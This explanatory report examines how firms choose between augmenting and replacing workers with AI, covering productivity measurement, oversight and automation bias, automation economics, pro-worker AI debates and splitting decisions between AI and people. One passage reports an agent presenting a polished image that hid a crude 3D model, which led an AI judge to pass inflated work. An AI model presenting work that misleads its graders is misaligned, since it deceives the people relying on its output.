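# Augmenting or replacing workers with AI: how a firm's deployment choices affect productivity, jobs, errors and oversight

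## What a firm decides when it deploys AI

A firm deploys AI when it gives an AI system some of the work that its employees do. In offices, most of these systems now run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write documents and operate other software. The distinction managers and economists usually draw between augmenting workers (helping them do their jobs) and replacing them is too coarse to be much use, because two companies can both say they are augmenting their staff while one of them is cutting a fifth of its workforce.

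A hypothetical company has 100 people on its customer support desk. They receive 5,000 messages a day, so each person handles about 50.

### Tasks, assistants and agents

A task is a unit of work within a job that either a person or a machine can do. On the support desk, the tasks include sorting messages by subject, finding the customer's order, deciding whether to pay a refund, writing the reply, and calming down someone whose parcel has gone missing. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found in their review, *AI and jobs*, that most research on AI and employment analyses tasks. They add that much of this research covers only whether a machine could technically do a task, and few papers examine whether firms actually adopt the machine.

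Augmentation means using AI to help a person who still does the task. (Economists give "labor-augmenting" a narrower formal meaning.) The AI is usually an assistant, a tool whose suggestions a worker can accept, edit or ignore. For example, an assistant might draft a reply to each message an employee receives, and the employee then sends it, rewrites it or throws it away.

Substitution is a deployment in which AI does a task that a person used to do, whether or not anyone loses a job. A common form is the supervised agent, a system that carries out the task while a person monitors it and can take over. For example, a customer service agent of this kind reads the customer's message, looks up the order, pays the refund and writes back. An employee watches the open conversations and steps into the ones that go wrong. When the agent hands a case to a person, this is called an escalation.

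The line between augmenting and replacing workers is less clear than the definitions suggest. If an employee sends every AI draft without reading it, the AI is called an assistant but is in practice doing the task. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some of the gains among inexperienced workers in experiments may come from "passive pasting", meaning that people hand in the AI's output unchanged.

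### Who does the task, who checks it, and who stays

When a firm chooses between an AI assistant and an AI agent, it decides whether a worker or the AI does the task. Who checks the work and how many people the firm employs are separate decisions, though people often talk as if the first choice determined them.

Suppose the firm gives an AI agent all the password resets and delivery questions, which make up 2,000 of the 5,000 daily messages. The staff now have 3,000 messages to answer, or 30 each. The firm could dismiss 40 people and leave the rest as busy as before. It could also keep all 100, have them call the customers with complicated problems, and open the desk on Sundays. In the second case, the firm would have automated two-fifths of its messages without cutting any jobs.

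Now suppose the firm gives all 100 people an AI assistant instead of buying an agent. Each person gets through 25% more messages, so 80 people can do the work of 100, and the firm lets 20 go. This is augmentation by any ordinary definition, even though it cuts jobs, because a person still answers every customer.

If output per worker rises by a fraction *g* and the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs only 1/(1 + *g*) of its former staff. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the typical productivity gain in field experiments at 15–30%, which would let a desk of 100 people shrink to between 77 and 87. Whether it shrinks depends on factors outside the software, such as whether message volume is growing and what managers want to do with the spare hours.

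The firm also decides separately how to check the agent's replies. If the agent answers 2,000 messages a day, the firm can require an employee to approve each reply before it goes out. At one minute per reply, that takes 33 hours of work a day, which is more than four full-time jobs. Reading one reply in twenty the next morning takes under two hours, but by then customers have already received any wrong answers. Waiting for complaints costs the least. The firm can use any of these methods with the same agent and the same number of staff, but they differ greatly in how many wrongly refused refunds anyone notices.

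The firm must also decide whether the person checking the system may overrule it or only report a problem to a supervisor. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a working paper on workplace design, treats this authority as a design choice separate from the interface and the division of tasks. Of the 120 papers it reviewed, only 14 dealt with this authority directly, compared with 87 on the psychological and social side of work.

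### Measuring the results

Four outcomes matter when judging a deployment, and a firm can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Productivity is output per hour of work. For the support desk, problems solved per hour is a better measure than messages answered per hour, which counts a useless answer as much as a good one. Since nobody can inspect every case, firms often treat repeat contact, when a customer returns with the same problem, as a sign that the first answer did not solve it. The calculation should include the hours of the people who check the AI, or the agent will look more productive than it is.

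Worker welfare covers pay, hours, job security, stress and how much say people have over their work. Researchers measure it with surveys and with records of pay, sick leave and resignations. If a firm dismisses 20 people and then surveys the other 80 about how they feel, the survey leaves out the worst-affected group.

The error rate is the share of finished work that is wrong. The sound way to measure it is to have someone grade a random sample of cases without knowing whether a person or an AI handled each one.

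Oversight quality is how often human checkers notice and correct the AI's errors in time. A firm can measure it by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the checkers catch. It needs its own measurement because the rate of errors reaching customers can stay the same while oversight gets worse. Suppose an agent gets 100 of its 2,000 replies wrong and the checkers catch 60, so 40 bad replies reach customers. A year later, a better agent gets only 40 of 2,000 wrong, but the checkers have grown used to it being right and catch none. The error rate for customers is 2% in both years, but in the second year the firm is paying for checks that catch nothing, and it has no protection if the agent starts failing in a new way. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

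### Why firms' results cannot simply be compared

Comparing firms that gave their staff AI assistants with firms that brought in agents and cut jobs would not reliably show which strategy works better. The firms chose their own strategies, and their reasons for choosing may also have affected how well they did.

Comparing firms that augment workers with firms that replace them can mislead because of the selection problem: how well a firm is already doing affects which option it chooses. For example, a company whose orders are growing by 30% a year has little reason to dismiss trained support staff, so it might keep them all and give them AI assistants. A year later, its revenue is rising and its support staff are content. A company that is losing customers might cut costs by replacing support staff with an AI agent, and still be losing customers a year later. Augmentation would appear to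 work better, even though the difference in growth existed before either company deployed AI.

Good management can distort results in the same way, since capable managers may introduce AI more carefully and also run everything else better. There is little direct evidence for this. Using a 2019–2020 survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers, Espinal Maya found that firms with better management practices also had better innovation results. This correlation predates generative AI's arrival in most workplaces, and it uses management practices as a proxy for workplace design. It makes the distortion plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

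The distortion can also favor substitution. A firm with tidy records and written procedures can hand tasks to an agent much more easily than one whose procedures are known only to a few experienced employees. If the firms with good records automate first, their success will make substitution look easier than it would be elsewhere.

Selection also happens inside a single firm. The AI agent on the support desk gets the password resets, so it will close a larger share of its cases than the humans do. The humans' closure rate will drop as soon as the agent arrives, only because they no longer get the easy cases.

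A randomized field experiment deals with this by assigning employees to groups at random. The firm draws lots to decide which 50 of its 100 employees get the assistant, and the other 50 work as before. Because the groups are random, they should be about equally skilled, motivated and experienced, apart from chance differences, which statisticians can allow for. If the group with the assistant then solves clearly more problems per hour, the assistant is the likely reason. "Field" means that people do their real jobs with real customers. Experiments at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba introduced AI into customer service in this way.

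Measured productivity gains vary with the study setting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials, where people do a set exercise, and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains are generally lower still in natural experiments, in which researchers study a change that happened for other reasons, such as a staggered rollout. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues take this as a sign that fitting AI into a working organization is difficult. They also found that over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, so the evidence is better for tasks like password resets than for complicated customer problems.

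Firms are willing to choose at random who gets a new tool, but hardly any will choose at random whom to dismiss. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from experiments about who should do a task and how to check it, but they mostly have to study the effect on jobs through payroll records and company histories, which bring back the selection problem.

### How fast the range of substitutable work has grown

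Even a perfect experiment measures only the AI system it tested, and these systems have changed very quickly. One of the clearest measures of that change is the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can do entire freelance projects without help.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of them past work that they bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis, and took a professional about 29 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces a version of the work. Three human evaluators compare that version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

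In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. It scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

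Better models account for only part of this. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that each agent in the first round had one hour and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and had added a second AI to criticize the work before the agent handed it in. A firm that buys AI also buys the tools around it, so the improvement is still real for the firm. The choice of model matters as well. In the same Anthropic table, Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, scores 21.3%.

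Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which is nearly all a support desk does, so the 41.3% is also not the share of the desk's work that AI could take over. Brand and Burnham argue that even if AI scored very high on self-contained projects like those tested, people would still be responsible for whole jobs and would spend more of their day delegating and checking.

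A test at the research group Epoch AI fits that view. Epoch gave leading models some of its own regular tasks and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the first test because a model could do it, and it now partly automates that task. The staff who used to make those charts have other tasks, so this is the same kind of substitution as when the support desk hands password resets to AI.

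Many older experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. An agent's failure at a task in 2024 is weak evidence about what an agent can do in late 2026. An assistant's success in 2023 is also weak evidence for choosing an assistant over an agent now, because agents were much worse then. The date of the system tested therefore matters more than the date of publication, which can be a year or two later. Findings about people, such as whether a tired employee reads the fortieth draft properly, probably stay valid for longer, although even these may change as errors become rarer and harder to spot.

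Checking methods can also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on earlier models, where it matched the human pass rate of about 3%. When the judge graded the newer GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and an evaluator would have had to open the accompanying 3D file to see that the actual model was crude and untextured.

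## Why firms lean toward replacing labor, and who bears the cost

A firm will usually give a task to an AI agent only if the agent can do it for less than the person doing it now. Economists often study this choice with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in a series of papers from 2018 onward. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and the firm gives each one to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less per unit of work.

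Suppose a support worker costs $30 an hour and looks up ten customers' orders in that time, so each lookup costs $3. The firm will give the task to an AI agent that does it for less, counting the cost of its mistakes. It will do so whether the agent costs $2.85 or $1.20 per lookup, but the effect on jobs is very different in the two cases.

### How many jobs a cheaper machine costs

When a machine takes over a task, the firm needs fewer people to make the same amount of product (the displacement effect). But the product also gets cheaper to make, so the firm can lower its price and sell more, and then it needs more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect).

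A hypothetical company sells customer support to online shops. It has 100 employees, wages are its only cost, and looking up orders accounts for 20% of that cost. A 1% price cut raises its sales by about 1.5% (a demand elasticity of 1.5). In this example, wages stay the same and the company passes all its savings on to the shops.

The $2.85 agent costs 95% as much as the workers. Of every $100 the company used to spend, $20 went on lookups, which now cost $19. Total cost falls by 1%, the shops pay 1% less, and sales rise by about 1.5%. Each answered message needs 80% of the labor it needed before, so the company employs 80 × 1.015, or about 81 people, 19 fewer than before.

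The $1.20 agent costs 40% as much as the workers. This cuts the cost of lookups from $20 to $8, and the total from $100 to $88. A 12% price cut raises sales by about 21%, so the company employs 80 × 1.21, or about 97 people.

In general, let *s* be the task's share of cost, *m* the machine's cost as a fraction of the worker's, and *e* the demand elasticity. Unit cost falls to *c* = 1 − *s*(1 − *m*) of its old level, and employment changes to (1 − *s*) ÷ *c*ᵉ of its old level. The 1 − *s* is the displacement effect, and dividing by *c*ᵉ adds the productivity effect. For a task that makes up 20% of cost, employment changes as follows:

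| Machine's cost relative to the worker's | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −20% | −19% | −18% |
| 40% | −15% | −3% | +10% |
| 10% | −12% | +8% | +31% |

If the elasticity is 1 or less, employment can't rise above its old level even when the machine is free. A support desk inside a shoe company faces this problem, since hardly anyone buys more shoes because the help desk got cheaper to run. Nearly all the labor the agent saves there is surplus, unless managers find other work for people to do. The same is true of a company that keeps its savings as profit instead of cutting prices. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gives airline pilots as an example of the opposite outcome. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for air travel grew so much that airlines ended up employing more pilots.

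Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $2.85 case "so-so automation" because the machine is just good enough to take the work but not good enough to make the product much cheaper. Of each $20 that used to go to workers, $19 now goes to the machine's supplier. The model implies that, for any one task, a mediocre AI agent harms jobs most, and the harm shrinks as the agent improves.

But better agents also take over more tasks. If the agent that costs 40% as much as a worker could do 80% of the company's work instead of 20%, employment would fall by 47% at the same elasticity of 1.5. The rapid rise in the share of freelance projects that AI can complete suggests that *s* is growing while *m* shrinks, and these changes have opposite effects on jobs. Only payroll data can show which effect has been stronger so far.

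Another force in the model is new tasks, meaning work that technology creates and that needs expertise nobody was paying for before. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. But new jobs don't always involve new tasks in this sense. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because most people can learn that work quickly.

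### What AI developers choose to build

The task model takes the machine and its price as given, but someone has to invent the machine first. In the theory of directed technical change, inventors put their effort into the technologies that are most profitable to develop. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which of two inputs, such as labor and capital, is more profitable to develop technology for.

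The price effect favors the scarce input, because what that input produces is expensive, so a technology that gets more out of it is worth more to each user. The market-size effect favors the plentiful input, because the technology has more of it to work with, so more of the technology can be sold. In the model, the relative profit from the two kinds of invention is the relative price of what the inputs produce, raised to a power, times the relative quantity of the inputs.

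When an input becomes more plentiful, the two forces push in opposite directions. Which one is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. When it is above 1, firms can swap inputs easily, so a plentiful input keeps most of its value and the market-size effect is stronger. When it is below 1, firms need the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so the scarce one becomes very valuable and inventors concentrate on getting more out of it.

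Technology that augments a scarce input doesn't always make that input more valuable. In economists' narrow sense, a "labor-augmenting" technology makes one hour of work count as more than one. Suppose a workshop needs one person per machine, and a new tool lets each person run two. The workshop now has more labor than its machines can use, so an extra worker is worth less to it and an extra machine is worth more. This partly explains Acemoglu's finding that when an input becomes more plentiful, technology shifts in ways that raise demand for it relative to the other input, whether the elasticity of substitution between the two is above or below 1.

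Computing power has become far more plentiful relative to workers. If the theory holds, invention should therefore be shifting relative demand away from labor and toward computing. Wages could still rise, but by less than if invention had shifted relative demand toward labor.

Developers face similar incentives when they choose which workers' tasks to automate. The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics with median pay of $79,000, so their employers pay them roughly $13 billion a year. A product that did a tenth of their work could bring in at most about $1.3 billion a year from American customers. Data scientists earn roughly $28 billion a year in total, because there are more of them and they are paid more. An agent that can handle email, spreadsheets and databases in any office has a much larger market than a product for either occupation, which is probably one reason developers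 put so much effort into general agents.

Firms that buy these products reinforce the pattern. If most AI on sale is built to take over tasks, managers will compare its cost with their current wage bill, and each sale will give developers more money and experience for building the next version. A tool for work that nobody does yet can't be compared with current wages, so its maker and buyer have to guess its value.

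This means that nobody in the chain has a particular reason to consider how a tool will affect workers' pay. It doesn't prove that developers automate too much, because following profit often leads firms to make things people want.

### How an assistant can lower pay

MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies by how they affect the value of expertise, the know-how a specific task requires. Expertise pays well when the work needs it and few people have it. In the United States, school crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days or less, whereas a controller needs years of training.

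Acemoglu and colleagues end up with five categories:

| Technology | What it does | Example | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper replacing a hand tool | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Moves a task from workers to machines | Cable-installing robot | No |
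| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen without a lab test | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fiber-optic cabling | Yes |

Only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers in this scheme. Most of what people call augmentation is in the rows where the effect on workers is ambiguous.

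They illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Aviation Maintenance Automator instructs an untrained person who wears a hard hat fitted with cameras and sensors. The AMT Assistant, named after the mechanics' job title, analyzes trained mechanics' photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then helps them on the job.

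An airline that bought the Automator would move diagnosis to the machine, even if it kept a person working on every plane and told its staff that it was augmenting them. Anyone who can use a screwdriver and follow directions could do the remaining work, so the airline would have no reason to keep paying $79,000 a year for it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect mechanics' pay to fall in this case even if airlines hire more of them.

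The Assistant is better for mechanics as a group, but it lets juniors do repairs that only experienced mechanics could do before. The juniors gain, while the experienced mechanics face more competition. Liftoff avoids this because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet, so there are few experienced workers to compete with. The three economists admit that this case is unusual.

Falling prices can also lower pay, even without new competition for jobs. Suppose an AI assistant lets every support worker in the industry answer 25% more messages, and competition between firms pushes the price per message down by 30%. Each worker then brings in 1.25 × 0.70, or 87.5%, of their previous revenue. That leaves less money to pay them, even though they are all more productive.

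Ride-hailing apps made it easier to work as a taxi driver and probably made the job pay worse. Drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets or own a taxi license. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States grew by well over half between 2000 and 2018, while their average annual earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers, according to calculations by Acemoglu and colleagues. Some of that fall could come from new drivers working fewer hours. The new drivers presumably preferred the work to their alternatives, so they gained while the existing drivers lost.

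There is much less evidence of this kind for AI. The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric has an assistant that drafts maintenance reports and suggests repairs. Engineers reportedly finish the reports in half the time, but Acemoglu and colleagues had no data on wages. They expect a positive effect on wages and may be right, but the tool could also let more people compete for the work.

### Costs that firms don't pay

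Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms automate even where the total costs exceed the benefits, because others bear part of the costs. They don't object to automation as such, since it makes many things cheaper.

Taxes can lead a firm to replace labor with software even when the software uses more resources. Suppose a task takes $100 of labor or $110 of software before tax. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labor and 5% to the cost of software, the firm will choose software because it costs $115.50 rather than $125. The US taxes labor more heavily than equipment and software, according to Brynjolfsson and to Acemoglu and colleagues. Brynjolfsson notes that the top federal tax rate in 2021 was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.

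Those two rates exaggerate the incentive for a firm that rents an AI agent by the month. The firm can deduct the subscription from its taxable profit just as it deducts wages, so the main tax difference it sees directly is payroll tax. Brynjolfsson also imagines two companies that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, and notes that the government collects far less from the second. That shortfall is a real problem for the government's budget, but the example compares total tax revenue and leaves out any tax the thousand people would pay in other jobs.

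Another problem comes from rents, which here means pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Say a support worker costs $30 an hour and could earn $24 in their next-best job, and an agent does the same work for $27. If the firm replaces the worker, it saves $3 an hour and the worker loses $6. Society is $3 an hour worse off, because the firm's saving came from the worker's pay rather than from a better way of doing the work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found firms aim automation at high-rent tasks. They add that a company in conflict with a union may automate to weaken the union, even when the machine isn't otherwise worth buying.

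Job losses also hurt people who had no part in the decision. When many people in one town lose their work, addiction, family breakdown and early death can rise there, and the firm bears almost none of the cost. Economists call such a cost an externality, and Brynjolfsson stresses it, as do Acemoglu and colleagues. The firm also doesn't pay to retrain the people it has dismissed, or bear most of the long-run cost to its industry when it automates the easy work on which juniors used to learn.

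New tasks may make up for the losses, but often much later and for other people. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and wages recovered only when railways, new factories and offices created better jobs. In the United States, automation after 1980 displaced mostly factory and clerical workers. Much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require more formal education than those workers had.

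Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" argues that these losers might never be compensated. The name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can imitate a person. As machines that imitate people get better, workers become easier to replace and lose bargaining power over pay. The owners of the machines gain money and then political influence. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but the people who needed that money would have less and less power to demand it.

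According to Brynjolfsson, three groups push toward the trap. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Politicians tax labor more than capital. Managers like to swap a machine into an existing process because it requires little reorganization, the result is easy to measure, and labor is the largest item in almost every budget.

Brynjolfsson thinks managers often misjudge even their own interests. He argues that if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new products. This is a good argument against firms that only want to do the same things with fewer people. But it assumes machines can do only the work people already did, so it applies less to AI that can also invent new products.

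Acemoglu and colleagues also trace the lean toward automation to AI developers. They argue that large AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and that start-ups want to sell to those companies. The three economists also blame an ideology in computer science that treats machines surpassing humans at everything as the highest goal. These claims are plausible but hard to test, and the economists concede that no authoritative estimates exist of where AI investment goes. The Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution, published a version of their paper. According to its abstract, the market failures cause "systematic underinvestment" in AI that helps workers. In the working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment."

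They argue that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement because an automated system has to be nearly flawless to be useful. This part of their case is less convincing now than it was in February 2026, given the year's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index. A firm can also profit from an agent that makes mistakes, provided that the mistakes cost little or somebody catches them.

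### Can anyone identify pro-worker AI in advance?

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage "pro-worker" technologies, which they define as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." The economist Joshua Gans replied that the definition contradicts itself, because expertise is valuable when it is scarce, and a technology that gives it to more people tends to make it less valuable. Under this definition, he argues, teaching everyone to read would not have been clearly pro-worker, since it removed the advantage of the few who already could.

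I don't think this objection is fatal, because the paper contains an answer to it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing, and they call expertise-leveling ambiguous, not bad. They want looser licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with AI tools can do more of what doctors do. Universal literacy would also count as ambiguous by their definition, yet it is a very good idea. But if some of the best technologies fail the pro-worker test, it isn't clear why governments should use it to guide policy.

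In an interview with MIT's Sloan business school, Johnson narrowed the test, saying that extending human capabilities to "new things that humans hadn't done before" tends to raise the value of expertise. This version avoids Gans's paradox because nobody's existing expertise becomes less scarce, but it also excludes most of the AI assistants that firms buy.

Gans's other complaint, that nobody can predict which technologies will help workers, is harder to answer, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform gave hearing-impaired drivers a tool that converts between speech and text so that they could phone customers. Their reviews caught up with other drivers', and they later outperformed those drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as pro-worker AI. But other drivers were already phoning customers, so the tool created no new task. It let a new group of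 workers do an existing one, which is the paper's definition of the ambiguous category of expertise-leveling.

They run into the same problem with an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work. They consider it potentially pro-worker, but guess that its technology is not very different from that of the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They write that the two differ in intention. If so, a government can't tell whether a tool is pro-worker by examining the software, and an employer can turn one kind of tool into the other after buying it.

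*There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that AI's effect on labor is a property of the economy, not of the AI. The employment table above supports much of this. The same agent at 40% of a worker's cost reduces employment by 15% where demand elasticity is 0.5 and raises employment by 10% where elasticity is 2.5. Still, the choice of tool matters within any one market. An airline faces the same demand for flights whether it buys the Automator or the Assistant, but its mechanics would be much better off with the Assistant.

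Gans also asks what exactly the market has failed to price, as it once failed to price pollution. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, raises the same question and argues that government planners know too little to pick the right technologies. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, even though the machines had seemed set to eliminate tellers' jobs.

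Unequal taxes, rents and harm to communities all answer Gans's question, because they are ordinary reasons for a price to be wrong. But nobody has shown how large they are for AI, and they don't obviously call for a special kind of AI. If the tax system favors software over people, the government can change the tax rates without deciding which software is pro-worker. Brynjolfsson reaches nearly the same conclusion. He concedes that officials probably can't define augmenting technologies in advance, and he proposes broad incentives that work like a carbon tax.

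Acemoglu and colleagues also accept that it is hard to target such technologies in general. They would start with health care and education, where the government is already a major customer. Public insurance paid for 43% of American health spending in 2023, so officials could favor tools that let nurses do more, and they wouldn't have to regulate the whole AI industry to do so. This seems more workable than a general policy of promoting pro-worker AI, although officials would still have to guess which tools would help workers.

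A firm has an easier problem than a government because it knows its wage bill, has some idea whether lower prices would bring in more customers, and can find out which employees have the expertise that a tool would make common. Johnson told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance," and that companies that only do this will miss much of what AI could earn them. That could well be true for a company with new services to sell, but replacing people may still be the most profitable choice for one whose customers want the same service at a lower price. This is why the costs that fall on others matter.

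## Choosing which tasks AI should do alone

Suppose a shop has to approve or refuse 1,000 refund claims. It can let an AI system decide all of them, let employees decide all of them, or show employees the AI's answers and let them make the final decisions. It can also split the claims, letting the AI decide some alone and employees decide the rest.

To split the claims, the firm needs some sign of which ones the AI will get right. Many AI systems can attach a probability to each answer, and an AI is "confident" about a claim when it gives a high probability to one of the two answers. Suppose the AI is confident about 700 claims and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 7 errors. It gets 20% of the other 300 wrong, which is 60 errors. People get 5% of the claims in each group wrong.

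On 1,000 claims, the AI alone makes 67 errors and people alone make 50. If the AI decides the 700 claims it is confident about and people decide the other 300, the total falls to 22 errors, 7 by the AI and 15 by people. A manager who compared only the totals for AI alone and people alone would keep people on all 1,000 claims, even though the AI makes a fifth as many errors as people on those 700.

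The benefit of AI advice depends on whether people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and false headlines. People who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while people who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 80% of the time.

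If the support staff behaved the same way, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI's advice would cut their errors on the 700 claims where it is confident from 35 to about 25. It would raise their errors on the other 300, where the AI is often wrong, from 15 to about 22.

| Who decides | Claims people handle | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 67 |
| People alone | 1,000 | 50 |
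| People with AI advice | 1,000 | about 47 |
| AI takes 700, people take 300 | 300 | 22 |

Real employees might discount advice that the AI was unsure about, which would help, but they might also resist its confident advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 373 people saw an AI's verdicts on whether statements were lies. They disagreed with the AI more when it was more confident, especially when its verdict was "lie".

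The split looks so good here partly because people are equally accurate on both groups of claims. If they got 1% of the 700 wrong and 14% of the 300, they would make 49 errors working alone, the same number as the split. The split would then save the labor on 700 claims without improving accuracy.

Berger and colleagues favor another arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person has no earlier answer to defend, and sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right. But a person still has to judge every case, and between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining past decisions, and did not test the arrangement with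 people working this way.

### When people count the same evidence twice

People who see an AI's answer can still do worse than the AI alone, even though they have their own knowledge as well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined their knowledge with the AI's answer correctly would always add value. It then analyzes what happens when people make one common mistake.

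In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number, such as the cost of repairing a customer's damaged laptop. The employee has seen photos and talked to the customer. The AI has the same photos and the records of past repairs. The model has four quantities:

- *h* is the precision of the person's information. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so better information has higher precision.
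- *a* is the precision of the AI's information, which stands for how capable the AI is.
- *p* is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, such as the usual cost of a laptop repair.
- *λ* is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

The average squared error is 1/(*p* + *h*) for the person alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI alone. For a person who correctly combines the AI's information with their own, it is 1/(*p* + *h* + *n*), where *n* is the precision of the part of the AI's information that is new to them.

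The mistake, called correlation neglect, is to treat the AI's estimate as if it came from entirely separate evidence. If the photos make the damage look worse than it is, both estimates will be too high. The employee then takes the AI's high estimate as confirmation of their own, and so counts the photos twice. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the average squared error becomes 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where the second term is the extra error caused by the overlap.

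The AI alone beats the advised person once *a* is greater than

*a*\* = [*h* − 2*λp* + √((*h* − 2*λp*)² + 8*λh*(*p* + *h*))] ÷ 4*λ*.

If *p* and *h* are both 1 and the AI shares 25% of its evidence with the employee, this threshold is about 2.6, meaning the AI's information has to be 2.6 times as precise as the employee's before the firm should take the employee out of the decision. The threshold falls to about 1.4 when the overlap is 50%, and to about 1 when it is 75%, so at that point the AI's information only has to be more precise than the employee's.

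When the overlap is above that 75% (in general, above ½ + *h*/(2(*p* + *h*))), advice is never the best arrangement. The firm should use the person alone while the person is better, and the AI alone once the AI is better. Advice from a weak AI can also leave people worse off than no advice, which happens when the overlap is above 50% and *a* is below (*p* + *h*)(2*λ* − 1).

The threshold exists only because people keep making this mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to avoid it and building AI that predicts what people miss, both of which would keep advice worthwhile for longer. Their result also leaves out wages. Even an employee who combines everything perfectly may add too little accuracy to justify the cost of their time. They also assume that the overlap between the AI's information and the employee's stays about the same as AI improves. That seems reasonable unless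 the firm gives the AI recordings of the phone calls, which would leave the employee with hardly any evidence of their own.

### An experiment on which cases to automate

The Bayesian model compares ways of doing a whole task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested dividing the cases within a task between AI and people. In 2024 they paid Americans recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

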